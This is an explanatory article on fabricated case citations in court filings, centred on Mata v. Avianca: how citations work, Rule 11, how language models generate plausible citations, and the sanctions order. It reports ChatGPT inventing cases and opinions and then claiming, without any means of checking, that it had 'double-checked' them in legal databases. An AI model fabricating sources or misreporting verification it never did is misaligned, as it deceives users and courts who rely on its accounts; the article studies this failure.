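# Fabricated case citations in court filings, from Mata v. Avianca to the 2025 wave

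## What a case citation is and how a language model writes one

A case citation is a short reference that lets a reader find the text of a court decision. A fabricated citation refers to a decision that does not exist, or joins the name of one case to the reference number of another. Fabricated citations were rare until lawyers and litigants began drafting court papers with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The first to draw wide attention came in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury suit against an airline, in which Judge P. Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan penalised two lawyers and their firm in June 2023. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, some from lawyers and some from self-represented (pro se) litigants. Researchers call a plausible but false statement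 from a language model a hallucination. A fabricated citation is one of the easier hallucinations to prove, because a reader can check whether it leads to the case it names.

### The parts of a citation

American courts decide disputes partly by following earlier decisions, or precedent. A ruling from a federal appeals court binds the trial courts beneath it, and a ruling from elsewhere may still persuade. So a lawyer who says that the law favours a client has to point to decisions, and the judge has to be able to read them. Salisbury University's *Legal Research*, a library guide, uses this real example:

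*Am. Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc.*, 60 F.3d 913, 915 (2d Cir. 1994)

| Part | What it means |
|---|---|
| *Am. Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc.* | The parties: a publisher of scientific journals and the oil company it sued |
| 60 | The volume |
| F.3d | The reporter, or series of law reports: here the Federal Reporter, third series, which prints decisions of the federal appeals courts |
| 913 | The page on which the decision begins |
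| 915 | The exact page the writer relies on, which lawyers call a pinpoint or pincite |
| 2d Cir. | The court: the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont |
| 1994 | The year of the decision |

A reporter citation gives the volume, series and first page, which are enough to find the case. Reporters print decisions in chronological order, according to Loyola University Chicago's guide for law students. Both government bodies and companies publish reporters, so one decision can have several citations. *Brown v. Board of Education* begins at 347 U.S. 483 in the official Supreme Court reports and at 74 S. Ct. 686 in a commercial series. Most trial court decisions never appear in a printed reporter. Lawyers cite many of these by a number that a database company has assigned, such as 2019 WL 1396975, where WL stands for Westlaw.

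A reader can find a case from the reporter citation alone, but the parties' names are a useful check because the name in the brief should match the name at the top of the cited page.

### Looking a case up

Most American lawyers look up citations in Westlaw, which belongs to Thomson Reuters, or its competitor LexisNexis, both of which charge for access. The reader types in "60 F.3d 913" and the decision opens, along with material that the company's editors have added. Westlaw's copy of Castel's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023) carries 43 headnotes, each a short summary of one legal point, and a yellow flag. The flag means that a Wyoming court "distinguished" the decision in February 2025, finding its own case different enough not to follow *Mata* on some point. Lawyers need such warnings because later courts can narrow or overturn a decision without changing its text.

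CourtListener is a free alternative from a nonprofit, the Free Law Project. According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, its lookup tool covers about 18.1 million citations and can check every citation in a block of text. The documentation includes two failed searches. The tool rejects "33 Umbrella 422", which is formatted like a citation, because no reporter has that name. "1 U.S. 200" names a real reporter and a real volume, but the tool returns "not found" because no such citation exists. The citations that language models invent are usually like the second example, with the correct form, so someone has to look them up to find the error.

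A "not found" result on CourtListener does not prove that a case is invented, though, because the collection has gaps. The citation may also contain a human error. The Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* points out that citations often have a misspelt name or a mistyped digit, and recommends further searches in a case law database, by case name and other terms. A case that cannot be found at all raises the suspicion of AI. An invented case therefore takes longer to check than a real one, which opens at the first attempt. Self-represented litigants have the most difficulty checking, because they usually have no subscription to the commercial databases.

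### What a signature certifies

In federal civil cases, whoever signs a filing is responsible for checking it. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer's signature on every pleading, motion or other paper, and a party without a lawyer must sign personally. Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign without thinking about what signing means. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, one lawyer in Philadelphia "simply signed his name" to a motion without reading the case law in it. The motion contained at least eight hallucinated citations.

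By presenting a paper to the court, the signer certifies four things, to the best of their knowledge and after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances":

- the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay;
- existing law supports its legal claims, or a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law does;
- its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation;
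- its denials of the other side's facts rest on evidence, or on a reasonable lack of information.

Nothing on the list mentions citations. In *Rules Suggestion* (2026), Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, asked the committee responsible for the rules to add that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited." The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in New York, had already found this duty in the existing text. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), its judges held that Rule 11 requires lawyers, at the very least, to read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that they exist. The judges could "think of no other way" to make sure that existing law supports an argument. *Use of Generative AI*, a notice from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, makes clear that the duty also applies to people without lawyers. The notice still allows filers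 to use chatbots.

Rule 11 punishes a lawyer for failing to check the law before signing a filing, though being wrong about the law is not enough by itself. A judge who finds a violation may impose a sanction, such as a fine or an order to pay the opponent's legal fees, but only as much as will deter the signer and others from doing the same. The signer's law firm normally shares the liability.

### How a model produces a citation

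A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The model writes a citation the same way it writes any other phrase, one token at a time.

The probabilities come first from pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large collection of text, have it predict each next token, and adjust its parameters (billions of numbers) so that the correct token becomes slightly more probable. These collections contain a good deal of law because court opinions and legal commentary are plentiful online. But the finished model has no copy of the Federal Reporter to consult. It has only what training left in its parameters, which Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, calls "parametric knowledge". Mik, a legal scholar in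 Hong Kong, warns that lawyers tend to treat it as a knowledge base or a search engine. The warning still applies to a model working from its parameters alone, although Mik's broader claim that such systems cannot reason no longer holds for later models.

Much of a citation follows a regular pattern, and models learn such patterns well in pretraining. A volume number and a reporter abbreviation follow the case name, and the citation ends with the court and year in parentheses. The year is partly predictable from the volume number because volumes are published in chronological order. Volume 92 of F.3d contains decisions from 1996, volume 516 from 2008, volume 772 from 2014 and volume 925 from 2019. A model trained on thousands of citations can therefore give a believable year for almost any volume, even if the particular case was not in its training data.

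The first page, by contrast, can't be worked out from the case name. *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* begins on page 1153 of volume 738 of F.2d only because other opinions filled the pages before it. A model can reproduce the name and page together only if the pair appeared in its training text, and probably more than once. *Brown v. Board of Education* appears with its citation in a vast number of opinions, textbooks and articles, while an employment appeal from 1984 may appear once or never. When Liu and colleagues had successive ChatGPT models draft legal documents, the early GPT-3.5 models cited mostly landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations each. That is roughly what one would expect if repetition fixes a citation in a model's parameters. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech developed the point about arbitrary facts into a mathematical argument.

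When the pair is missing, the model still computes a probability for every possible number, and the software still picks one. For example, Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, found a reference in the *Mata* papers to "Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp., 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984)", a decision that does not exist. The volume, page, court and year all match a real decision, *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*. According to the case law site Leagle, the plaintiff in that case sued for race discrimination after a coffee plant in Jacksonville fired him.

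The match with the court is curious, because a volume number indicates the year but not the court. The Federal Reporter prints decisions from all the federal appeals courts. Yet three more of the invented citations that Castel checked also pointed to pages of Eleventh Circuit decisions, and that was the court they named. Others pointed to the wrong court. One named the Fifth Circuit but pointed to a Fourth Circuit decision, and the citation for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the invented case that led the brief, named the Eleventh but pointed to a decision of the District of Columbia Circuit. Still, thirteen appeals courts share the volumes, so four matches among so few citations are more than chance would usually produce. The model may have retained pieces of some real citations, number and court together, and put the wrong case names in front of them.

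After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a legal question with a list of further questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it on examples of good answers, then have people or automated graders score its responses, and adjust its parameters towards the responses that score well. Post-training also affects abstention, which is how readily the model declines to answer or writes "I don't know".

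Retrieval happens later, when someone uses the model. Before the model answers, software searches a database or the web and adds the text it finds to the model's input. If the input includes the *Gibbs* opinion, the model can copy the case name and page number instead of reconstructing them. Retrieval depends on the search finding the right document, and the model can still describe that document incorrectly.

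### Fabricated and misgrounded citations

A misgrounded citation refers to a real source that does not support the claim attached to it. Liu and colleagues identified five types of false citation in actual filings, including both misgrounded citations and citations to sources that do not exist.

Two of the types are fabrications. A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a case that does not exist. In Pennsylvania, a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with the number 2019 WL 1396975, which belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a decision from a different court. *Holliday* falls between these examples because its name belongs to no decision but its number belongs to a real one.

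In the other three types, the decision is real, but the page reference is wrong, the quoted words do not appear in the opinion, or the opinion does not support the proposition. The last of these is the plainest form of misgrounding. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a defamation suit, the defendant's lawyer wrote that in *Blackwell v. Eskin* the Pennsylvania Superior Court had "emphasized" a certain requirement for plaintiffs. The court did decide *Blackwell*, and the reporter citation is correct, but the opinion does not address that requirement.

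A database lookup exposes a fabricated citation, but somebody has to read the case to catch a misgrounded one, and lawyers were stretching precedents long before they had chatbots. Mik stresses that many legal questions have more than one defensible answer, so even after reading the case, two competent readers may disagree about whether a model has misstated a holding. Any count of misgrounded citations therefore depends partly on the judgment of whoever did the counting.

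### Two hypotheses about invention

A model that lacks a citation can write one anyway, with no sign of doubt. One hypothesis is that this is a grounding failure, an error that occurs because the output is not tied to a source or to the facts. On this account, *Holliday* appeared because the model had no case law to consult and had to build a citation from its parameters. The natural remedy would be to retrieve real decisions from a database.

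The other hypothesis is that fabrication is an alignment failure, meaning that training made the model pursue something other than what its users need. A lawyer needs either a real case or a plain admission that the model cannot supply one. If training rewards a complete, plausible answer more than abstention, the model will learn to produce such an answer whether or not it has the fact. The remedy would then be for developers to change what they reward.

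Lack of access to case law and training that rewards guessing could both contribute to the same invented case. If lack of access is the only cause, inventions should nearly disappear once a model can search real cases. If rewarded guessing is the cause, even a model with no database should invent far fewer cases once its training makes "I don't know" the better answer.

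## The Mata v. Avianca filing and the sanctions order, 2023

Roberto Mata took an overnight Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York on August 27, 2019. He later alleged that an employee's metal serving cart hit his left knee and that the injury kept him from working. The court never had to decide whether this was true. Avianca argued that he had sued too late, and his lawyers cited invented cases in response.

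The Montreal Convention, a treaty that governs injuries on international flights, gives a passenger two years from arrival to sue. Mata first sued in July 2020, a year before that deadline. In November his lawyers learned that Avianca had filed for bankruptcy in May. A bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which bars lawsuits against the company. Mata dropped that suit in January 2022, after Avianca had emerged from bankruptcy, and filed a new one in a New York state court on February 2. The deadline had passed in August 2021. Avianca moved the case to federal court and, on January 13, 2023, asked Castel to dismiss it.

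Mata's side could argue that New York's three-year deadline for negligence claims applied instead of the treaty's two-year one, or that the bankruptcy had "tolled" the treaty's deadline, meaning that the clock stopped while the stay was in force. Real decisions went against both arguments. When Castel eventually dismissed the suit, he followed *Ireland v. AMR Corp.* (2014), in which another federal judge in New York had rejected the same bankruptcy argument and called the treaty's two years a "hard stop". A lawyer researching the point in a full database would probably have found *Ireland* and had to argue against following it.

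### Why Schwartz turned to ChatGPT

Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with about 30 years' experience at the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, had handled Mata's claim from the start. He had always practised in state court and was not admitted to practise in the federal court in Manhattan, so when the case moved there, his colleague Peter LoDuca became the lawyer of record while Schwartz continued to do the work.

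The firm had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account. It used a research service called Fastcase, but Schwartz found that he could not search federal decisions there. A partner later blamed a billing error, according to Lee's running notes from the sanctions hearing, *Lawyer Suing Avianca Used ChatGPT Which Invented 6 Cases*. Schwartz also tried Google, then ChatGPT, which he had never used for work but knew about from articles and his college-aged children.

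The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces much of Schwartz's sworn declaration, in which he said he believed the program was a sophisticated search engine that answered in ordinary language. In court he called it a "super search engine". This mistake explains much of what followed, because someone who thinks a search engine returned a case will assume the case exists, and will take a failure to find it elsewhere as a gap in the other database.

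Schwartz later gave the court his chat history, and Castel quoted the prompts in the sanctions order:

- The first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the Montreal Convention. ChatGPT described the treaty, deadlines and the bankruptcy stay in general terms, and concluded that a bankruptcy filing does toll the deadline. It cited no cases.
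- Schwartz then asked it to "provide case law in support" of that conclusion.
- He followed with "show me specific holdings in federal cases" where an airline's bankruptcy had stopped the clock.
- Later prompts included "show me more cases" and "give me some cases" in which the treaty allowed tolling.

In Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up."

The first of these prompts asked for an argument, and every later one that Castel quoted took its conclusion for granted, so none asked what the law was. At the hearing, by Lee's account, Castel asked Schwartz whether he had wanted an objective view or only cases for his own side, and Schwartz answered that he had asked for the program's analysis. The prompts support Castel's suspicion that he wanted only favorable cases. Lawyers often put one-sided questions to databases too, but a database returns nothing when it has no relevant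 cases, while ChatGPT could still produce an answer.

ChatGPT's first answer included one qualification, that the outcome depended on the law of the country where the passenger sued. Castel pointed out that this was also misleading, because courts have generally read the treaty as setting a uniform deadline.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT for the full decisions. Each time, it supplied text labelled a "brief excerpt", with the names of the parties, some legal analysis and further citations. In his declaration, he conceded that he should have been more sceptical when it never produced the full text. He had assumed that the program was selecting the passages relevant to his search.

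### The filing of March 1

The result was LoDuca's ten-page *Affirmation in Opposition*, dated February 28, 2023. Lawyers in New York state courts use affirmations, which are sworn statements, where the federal court's local rules called for an ordinary legal brief. LoDuca therefore declared "under penalty of perjury" that a set of legal arguments was true. The heading gives the client's first name as Roberta instead of Roberto.

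LoDuca cited five decisions to argue that state law applied, among them *Shaboon v. Egyptair*, from Illinois, and *Peterson v. Iran Air*, from the federal trial court in the District of Columbia. The summaries of these two are nearly identical. In both, the court notes that a passenger may sue in the country where they live or have their main place of business, and that the plaintiff met this requirement by suing in state court. Only the place differs, Illinois in one and "Washington" in the other.

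The bankruptcy argument rested on *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. LoDuca quoted a long passage from it in which the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, agrees that a bankruptcy stay suspends the treaty's deadline. A second long quotation came from *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, which *Varghese* supposedly followed. It gave the dates on which Korean Air petitioned for bankruptcy, the passengers filed their complaint and the bankruptcy court lifted the stay. A reader who did not look up the cases would have thought Mata had exactly the authority he needed, from a court one step below the Supreme Court and on almost identical facts.

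Schwartz, who had worked with LoDuca for more than 25 years, had written the document. LoDuca told the court that he read it for "flow" and for large grammatical errors. He did not look up any of the cases or ask Schwartz how he had found them.

Some of the cited decisions were real, but according to Castel, only one fully supported the point for which the lawyers cited it, and one other did so in part. The one that fully supported its point was *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*, a Supreme Court decision on what a complaint must contain, which federal lawyers cite very often.

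### Avianca's reply and the orders to produce the cases

Avianca answered on March 15 with a five-page brief. Its lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's arguments. They listed seven by name, in quotation marks, to distinguish decisions that did not exist from real ones that Mata's side had misused. *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (Willison, 2023) compiles a timeline from the court docket and quotes the passage on *Zicherman*. Avianca's lawyers knew of a Supreme Court case with that name, but it dated from 1996, had come up through the courts in New York, and did not concern the deadline for suing.

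LoDuca forwarded the brief to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it and did not tell LoDuca what it contained. "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere," he recalled thinking. "Maybe it's unpublished." But the case was cited as 925 F.3d 1339, which refers to a page in a printed book. When Castel raised this at the hearing, Schwartz said he had thought "F.3d" meant "federal district, third department". Castel did not believe Schwartz, who had been a litigator for some 30 years and agreed moments later that it meant the third edition of the Federal Reporter.

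Neither lawyer withdrew the filing. Castel searched for the cases himself, failed to find several, and on April 11 ordered LoDuca to file copies of eight. The next day he added *Zicherman* to the list. He warned that he would dismiss the suit if LoDuca did not file the copies. Schwartz later testified that he had understood the order to mean that the court had looked for the cases and could not find them.

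LoDuca asked the court for another week, saying he was on vacation, when it was actually Schwartz who was on vacation. Castel treated this as a deliberate lie. The false statement won the extension and hid that LoDuca was not doing the work.

LoDuca submitted the copies on April 25 with his *Response in Opposition to Motion* (2023), an affidavit that he signed but Schwartz had drafted. Two of the eight attachments were cases that Schwartz had obtained from Fastcase, and he had gone back to ChatGPT for the other six. LoDuca swore that the copies might not be complete and were "only what is made available by online database", without naming the database. He vouched for *Varghese*, a federal appeals decision, while also swearing that he could not locate *Zicherman*, another federal appeals decision "which was cited by the Court in Varghese".

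The papers also had visible defects. Schwartz dated his notarisation of LoDuca's signature 25 January 2023, three months before the date on the affidavit. He told the court that he had reused an old form and forgotten to change the month. Willison noticed that the first five exhibits were scans of screenshots that still showed the down arrow of the ChatGPT interface.

Avianca's lawyers wrote to the court the next day that they had searched Westlaw for the two opinions attributed to federal appeals courts and found neither. They had also looked up the docket numbers printed on the opinions' first pages in the federal courts' electronic records and found other cases. On May 4, Castel issued an order that began, "The Court is presented with an unprecedented circumstance," and required LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned.

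### Inside the invented opinions

Castel examined three of the six opinions in detail, those attributed to federal courts. Their docket numbers, which courts assign when a case begins, and their reporter citations all belonged to other cases.

| Invented opinion | Real case with that docket number | Real case at that reporter citation |
|---|---|---|
| *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* | *J.D. v. Azar*, D.C. Circuit, which begins on page 1291 |
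| *Miller v. United Airlines*, 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | *Vitale v. First Fidelity* | *Greenleaf v. Garlock*, Third Circuit, which begins on page 352 |
| *Petersen v. Iran Air*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | *Cummins-Allison v. Kappos* | *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, D.D.C., which begins on page 121 |

The docket numbers are weak evidence about what the model had learned. Courts number their cases in sequence each year, so almost any well-formed number belongs to a real case. The citation for *Petersen* is more striking because it gives the first page, court and year of a real decision under the wrong name. The citation for *Holliday*, a case cited in *Varghese*, follows the same pattern.

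The fake *Varghese* opinion lists three judges. Adalberto Jordan and Robin Rosenbaum sit on the Eleventh Circuit, but Patrick Higginbotham is a Fifth Circuit judge. His name alone would not have proved the opinion fake, since judges sometimes sit as visitors on other courts. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk showed that it was by confirming that no party called Varghese had appeared there since the court's electronic filing system began in 2010.

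The opinion's account of the case is also inconsistent. It begins as a claim by Susan Varghese over the wrongful death of George Scaria Varghese. The plaintiff then becomes Anish Varghese, whom an airline kept off an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York via Guangzhou. The opinion abruptly mentions arbitration. The plaintiff files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy (liquidation) as a tactical response to losing in the lower court, but is later in Chapter 13 (repayment plans for individuals) without explanation. The airline has also filed for bankruptcy, in China. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". Many quotation marks are unpaired, and the text ends abruptly without a conclusion.

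The plaintiff's own bankruptcy would not have helped Mata either. As the passage in the March filing correctly explains, the automatic stay protects a bankrupt person or company from being sued. It would not have stopped a bankrupt passenger from suing an airline. The excerpt that Schwartz quoted reads like competent law, but the longer text around it uses the right legal terms to describe events that do not support the ruling.

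*Varghese* in turn cites other decisions that do not exist, and two of these have the name and volume number of a real case but the wrong series of reports. The real *Zicherman* is at 516 U.S. 217, in the Supreme Court's reports; the invented one is at 516 F.3d 1237. A real Second Circuit decision called *In re BDC 56 LLC* is at 330 F.3d 111, while the one in *Varghese* is at 330 B.R. 466, in a series devoted to bankruptcy. Castel recorded this pattern without comment. Volume numbers run into the hundreds, so two exact matches are unlikely to be luck and are further evidence that the model had retained pieces of real citations. *Ehrlich v. American Airlines*, which LoDuca cited directly, may be a third example. He placed it at 360 N.J. Super. 360, in the reports of a New Jersey court, and the decision of that name that Castel cited when dismissing the suit is at 360 F.3d 366. This example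 is less certain because Castel never listed the New Jersey citation among the inventions.

Other citations in *Varghese* are correct, but the cases don't support the points they are cited for. *Varghese* cites *Kaiser Steel v. W.S. Ranch* on how the bankruptcy stay affects deadlines, but that case is about whether a federal court should have waited for a state court in New Mexico. *Begier v. I.R.S.* is a bankruptcy case on a different question, and *In re Rimstat* is about Rule 11 sanctions against a lawyer.

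*Miller*, the shortest of the three, consists of two introductory paragraphs and stops in the middle of a reference to the Bankruptcy Act of 1898. It applies the Warsaw Convention, which governed international flights before the Montreal Convention, to the crash of United Airlines Flight 585 in 1991. The crash was real, but the flight was domestic, from Denver to Colorado Springs. In the opinion, United files for bankruptcy in December 1992. Castel found no public record of a filing around that time; United filed for bankruptcy ten years later. One of the defence lawyers has the same name as Alberto R. Gonzales, a former US Attorney General.

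The *Petersen* opinion confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington, as the March summary did. It also cites itself, quoting page 126 of *Petersen v. Iran Air* as precedent for its own ruling. And it contradicts the brief, in which LoDuca told the court in March that the judge in *Petersen* upheld the power of state courts to hear such claims. The copy he filed in April, which spells the name slightly differently, rejects as "unavailing" the plaintiff's argument that Washington's state courts have that power. If the summary and the excerpt had both come from a stored decision, they should at least have agreed on who won. The model seems to have composed each one separately.

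Some readers doubted that ChatGPT had written these texts without deliberate coaxing. Willison, a programmer, tried in late May to make it expand *Varghese* into a full opinion and found this surprisingly hard. Given the same prompt about the nonexistent case, ChatGPT sometimes invented a realistic summary and sometimes apologized that it "couldn't find any information" about it. He wondered whether the lawyers had produced the April exhibits deliberately, to cover an innocent mistake in March, but cautioned that the product might have changed since then. In his June declaration, Schwartz said he had asked ChatGPT for the cases and received excerpts. His account makes an innocent explanation of the texts more likely, and Castel accepted that ChatGPT had generated them.

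### The admission and the hearing

The court learned that ChatGPT had been used on May 25, twelve weeks after the filing. LoDuca submitted an affidavit explaining that Schwartz had done the research, and Schwartz submitted one admitting that six of the cases came from the chatbot. Schwartz wrote that he had used it "to supplement the legal research performed", and he attached screenshots of its responses stating that the cases were real. The next day Castel extended the threat of sanctions to Schwartz and the firm.

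Weiser and Schweber (2023) reported in the New York Times article *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself* that nearly 70 people came to the hearing on June 8. It lasted about two hours. LoDuca answered "No" when Castel asked whether he had read any of the cases, and no again when asked whether he had done anything to make sure they existed. Castel read some of *Varghese* aloud and asked Schwartz, "Can we agree that's legal gibberish?" According to Lee, Schwartz replied that he could see it now, but had thought at the time he was looking at excerpts.

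Two of Schwartz's other answers were more damaging. Castel asked what research ChatGPT had supplemented. Schwartz said that he had gone to Fastcase first and had confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases there. When pressed, he agreed that ChatGPT had not supplemented his research but had been his research. Castel also asked whether he had looked for the full text of *Varghese*, and Schwartz said he had but couldn't find it. His testimony did not make clear whether he searched before the March filing or only before the April affidavit. Either way, as Castel observed, when Schwartz gave the court a document that relied on *Varghese*, he already knew he could not find the decision and did not say so.

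Neumeister (2023) reported for the Associated Press that both lawyers apologised and blamed ChatGPT for tricking them. Schwartz's lawyer argued that the public needed a stronger warning about the program.

### Why the court found bad faith

Castel issued the sanctions order on June 22. He began by accepting that lawyers may use "a reliable artificial intelligence tool", so he did not treat the use of ChatGPT as misconduct in itself.

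Castel found a violation of Rule 11. He reasoned that a fake opinion is not the "existing law" on which the rule requires a legal claim to rest, and that it gives a court no ground for changing the law either. Schwartz could instead have acknowledged *Ireland*, a trial court decision that did not bind Castel, and argued that it was wrongly decided. He would probably have lost, but a bad argument of that kind would not have put him at risk of a penalty.

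The duty also continues after filing. Since 1993, Rule 11 has covered "later advocating" a claim as well as signing it, and Castel treated failing to correct a pending paper as a form of later advocacy. The lawyers never withdrew the March filing, and every week they left it in place therefore counted against them.

The harder question was whether the lawyers had acted in bad faith. When an opponent asks for sanctions under Rule 11, the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. A lawyer who does neither can be punished for objectively unreasonable conduct, whatever they believed. But Castel had raised the matter himself, without a request from Avianca, so there had been no 21-day period. In that situation, Second Circuit precedent requires more than gross carelessness. The judge must find subjective bad faith, a standard close to the one for contempt of court.

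Castel had no proof that either man knew in March that the cases were fake, so he relied on conscious avoidance, a doctrine borrowed from criminal law. Under it, courts treat someone as knowing a fact if they were aware of a high probability that it was true and deliberately avoided confirming it. The doctrine doesn't apply to someone who actually believed the opposite, and this was Schwartz's defence. He swore that until May 4 he "still could not fathom" that ChatGPT could invent cases.

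Castel rejected this because of what Schwartz already knew by then. Schwartz had read Avianca's brief, had understood from the April orders that the court could not find the cases, and had failed to find either *Varghese* or *Zicherman* himself. Someone could keep believing in a tool after one such warning, but four are hard to explain away, and a single visit to a bar association library would have shown whether the cases existed. Schwartz had also hurt his credibility by describing ChatGPT as a supplement and by giving two accounts of the screenshots. In May he offered them as evidence that the program had misled him, but in June he said the same answers had confirmed his suspicions.

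Castel found that Schwartz had committed a violation in his April affidavit, not in the brief he wrote in March. In the judge's view, poor and sloppy research alone would only have been unreasonable. He found bad faith because Schwartz answered a direct court order with more fabricated material and did not disclose his failed searches.

LoDuca had read neither the cases nor Avianca's brief. His lawyer argued that he had no reason to suspect a trusted colleague. Castel answered that an inadequate inquiry might be innocent but that making none was bad faith, especially since LoDuca knew that Schwartz had little experience of federal law and limited research tools. He found that LoDuca had committed two violations, by signing the March filing and by swearing to the April affidavit, which on its face reported a missing case and attached incomplete ones. He also counted LoDuca's lie about the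 vacation against him.

The court's reasoning is more convincing for April than for March. When LoDuca signed the March document, nobody had yet questioned the cases, and it is not obvious that he was aware of a high probability that they were fake. By the time he signed the April document, he had received two court orders. The firm disputed the entire finding. In a statement quoted in ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, it called the episode "a good-faith mistake in failing to believe" that technology could make up cases.

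Castel wrote that if the lawyers had come clean after Avianca's brief, or after the April orders, "the record now would look quite different." Instead they "doubled down" and did not "begin to dribble out the truth" until May 25. This delay mattered legally because Castel was acting on his own initiative, so a higher standard applied and he could not sanction Schwartz without finding bad faith. He would have had far less evidence of it if Schwartz had admitted the mistake in March.

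### The penalty

Castel judged that $5,000, payable to the court, was enough for deterrence, and made the two lawyers and the firm jointly liable for it.

Castel kept the penalty low for several reasons. Neither lawyer had a disciplinary record, and neither had acted for money or out of malice. He thought their remorse was sincere and a repeat unlikely, and he took into account the heavy publicity they had already received. The firm had arranged training on AI, so he saw no point in ordering more. Avianca had not asked for its legal fees. He also considered two harsher laws but applied neither. Forging a federal judge's signature is a crime, but the fake opinions had no signatures or seals. Another statute penalises lawyers who drag out a case, but he did not find delay among the harms here.

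The harms he did list were the time Avianca and the court lost, the damage to the reputation of judges whose names appeared on bogus rulings, and the risk that a future litigant would pretend to doubt a real ruling. Invented cases are also hard to remove once they are in the record. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and the firm accidentally included three of them in the table of authorities of their first brief and had to correct it.

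Castel also ordered the lawyers and the firm to write, within 14 days, to Mata and to every judge named as the author of one of the six opinions, enclosing the sanctions order, the transcript of the hearing and the April papers. He did not require an apology, because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology." Konnath reported in *Attys Behind ChatGPT Fiasco Apologize To Client, 7 Judges* (2023) that the lawyers apologised anyway, to their client and to seven federal and state judges.

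On the same day as the sanctions order, Castel dismissed Mata's suit because it was filed too late. His separate seven-page opinion relied on real precedents and did not mention ChatGPT.

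## Why ChatGPT confirmed that its invented cases were real

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether its cases existed. He attached smartphone screenshots of the exchange to his May 25 affidavit, and Castel reprinted them in an appendix to the sanctions order. Reason's *A Lawyer's Filing "Is Replete with Citations to Non-Existent Cases"* (2023), a blog post about the affidavit, transcribes all three questions and answers.

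Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "Is varghese a real case". It answered yes and gave the full name and reporter citation. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT apologised and wrote that, "upon double-checking", it had found that the case "does indeed exist" in databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. He then asked, "Are the other cases you provided fake", and ChatGPT answered that they were real and could be found in the same two databases.

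### Two accounts of one exchange

Schwartz explained these screenshots to the court twice. He first swore, in his *Affidavit* (2023), that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content" and that he had relied on a source that turned out to be unreliable. He did not say when he had asked the questions, but Castel thought the wording strongly suggested that he had asked them before one of the two filings, in March or April, and that the answers had misled him.

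In the June declaration, which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, Schwartz said he asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real only after Castel's order of May 4. By then he "highly suspected" that *Varghese* was fake, and ChatGPT's answer confirmed to him that it was responding "without regard for the truth". By his account, the answers did no harm because the court already had both papers.

The third question sounds as if Schwartz had doubts when he asked it, which fits the June version. But he had reason to doubt from mid-March, when he read Avianca's brief, so the wording doesn't establish the date.

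In the screenshots, Schwartz identified the case only as "varghese", and ChatGPT replied with the airline, volume and page. He also referred to "the other cases you provided". He was almost certainly continuing a conversation in which ChatGPT had already written about the invented case.

### Why asking was no check

A chatbot's software normally sends the model the conversation so far each time the user adds a message, and the model continues the text. Schwartz's first question would have gone through these steps:

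1. The software placed the question after the earlier conversation, with the case names, citations and excerpts that ChatGPT had written.
2. The model had only its parameters and the conversation to work from, with no connection to Westlaw, LexisNexis or any court's records.
3. Its parameters held no record of *Varghese*, but they held no record that the case was missing either. Nobody publishes lists of decisions that courts never issued. The conversation, meanwhile, contained several confident references to it.
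4. "Yes" was a likely way to continue such a text. The software added it, and the model then had to continue a text in which the answer was already yes.

ChatGPT therefore produced the confirmation the same way it had produced the citation, without any new evidence. A colleague who answered "yes, I double-checked" would have looked the case up in a database, but Willison pointed out that ChatGPT had no means of double-checking anything. He guessed that the phrase came from its training text, in which people who are asked whether they are sure often reply that they have checked. The apology for earlier confusion also looks like a stock phrase, since the transcribed exchange contains no such confusion.

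ChatGPT picks each token partly at random, which would explain why Willison got different replies to the same prompt about *Varghese*. Repeating a prompt several times may therefore reveal uncertainty that isn't apparent from a single reply.

Asking a current model Schwartz's question would be a poor test of whether it can check its own answers, because *Varghese* is now one of the best-known fake cases in American law. A model can learn from news coverage that the case doesn't exist.

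### Direct and indirect questions

Two research groups published experiments on this problem in May 2023, the month of Schwartz's affidavit. Both used models that are now long out of date, but the design of the experiments isolates what went wrong in his exchange with ChatGPT.

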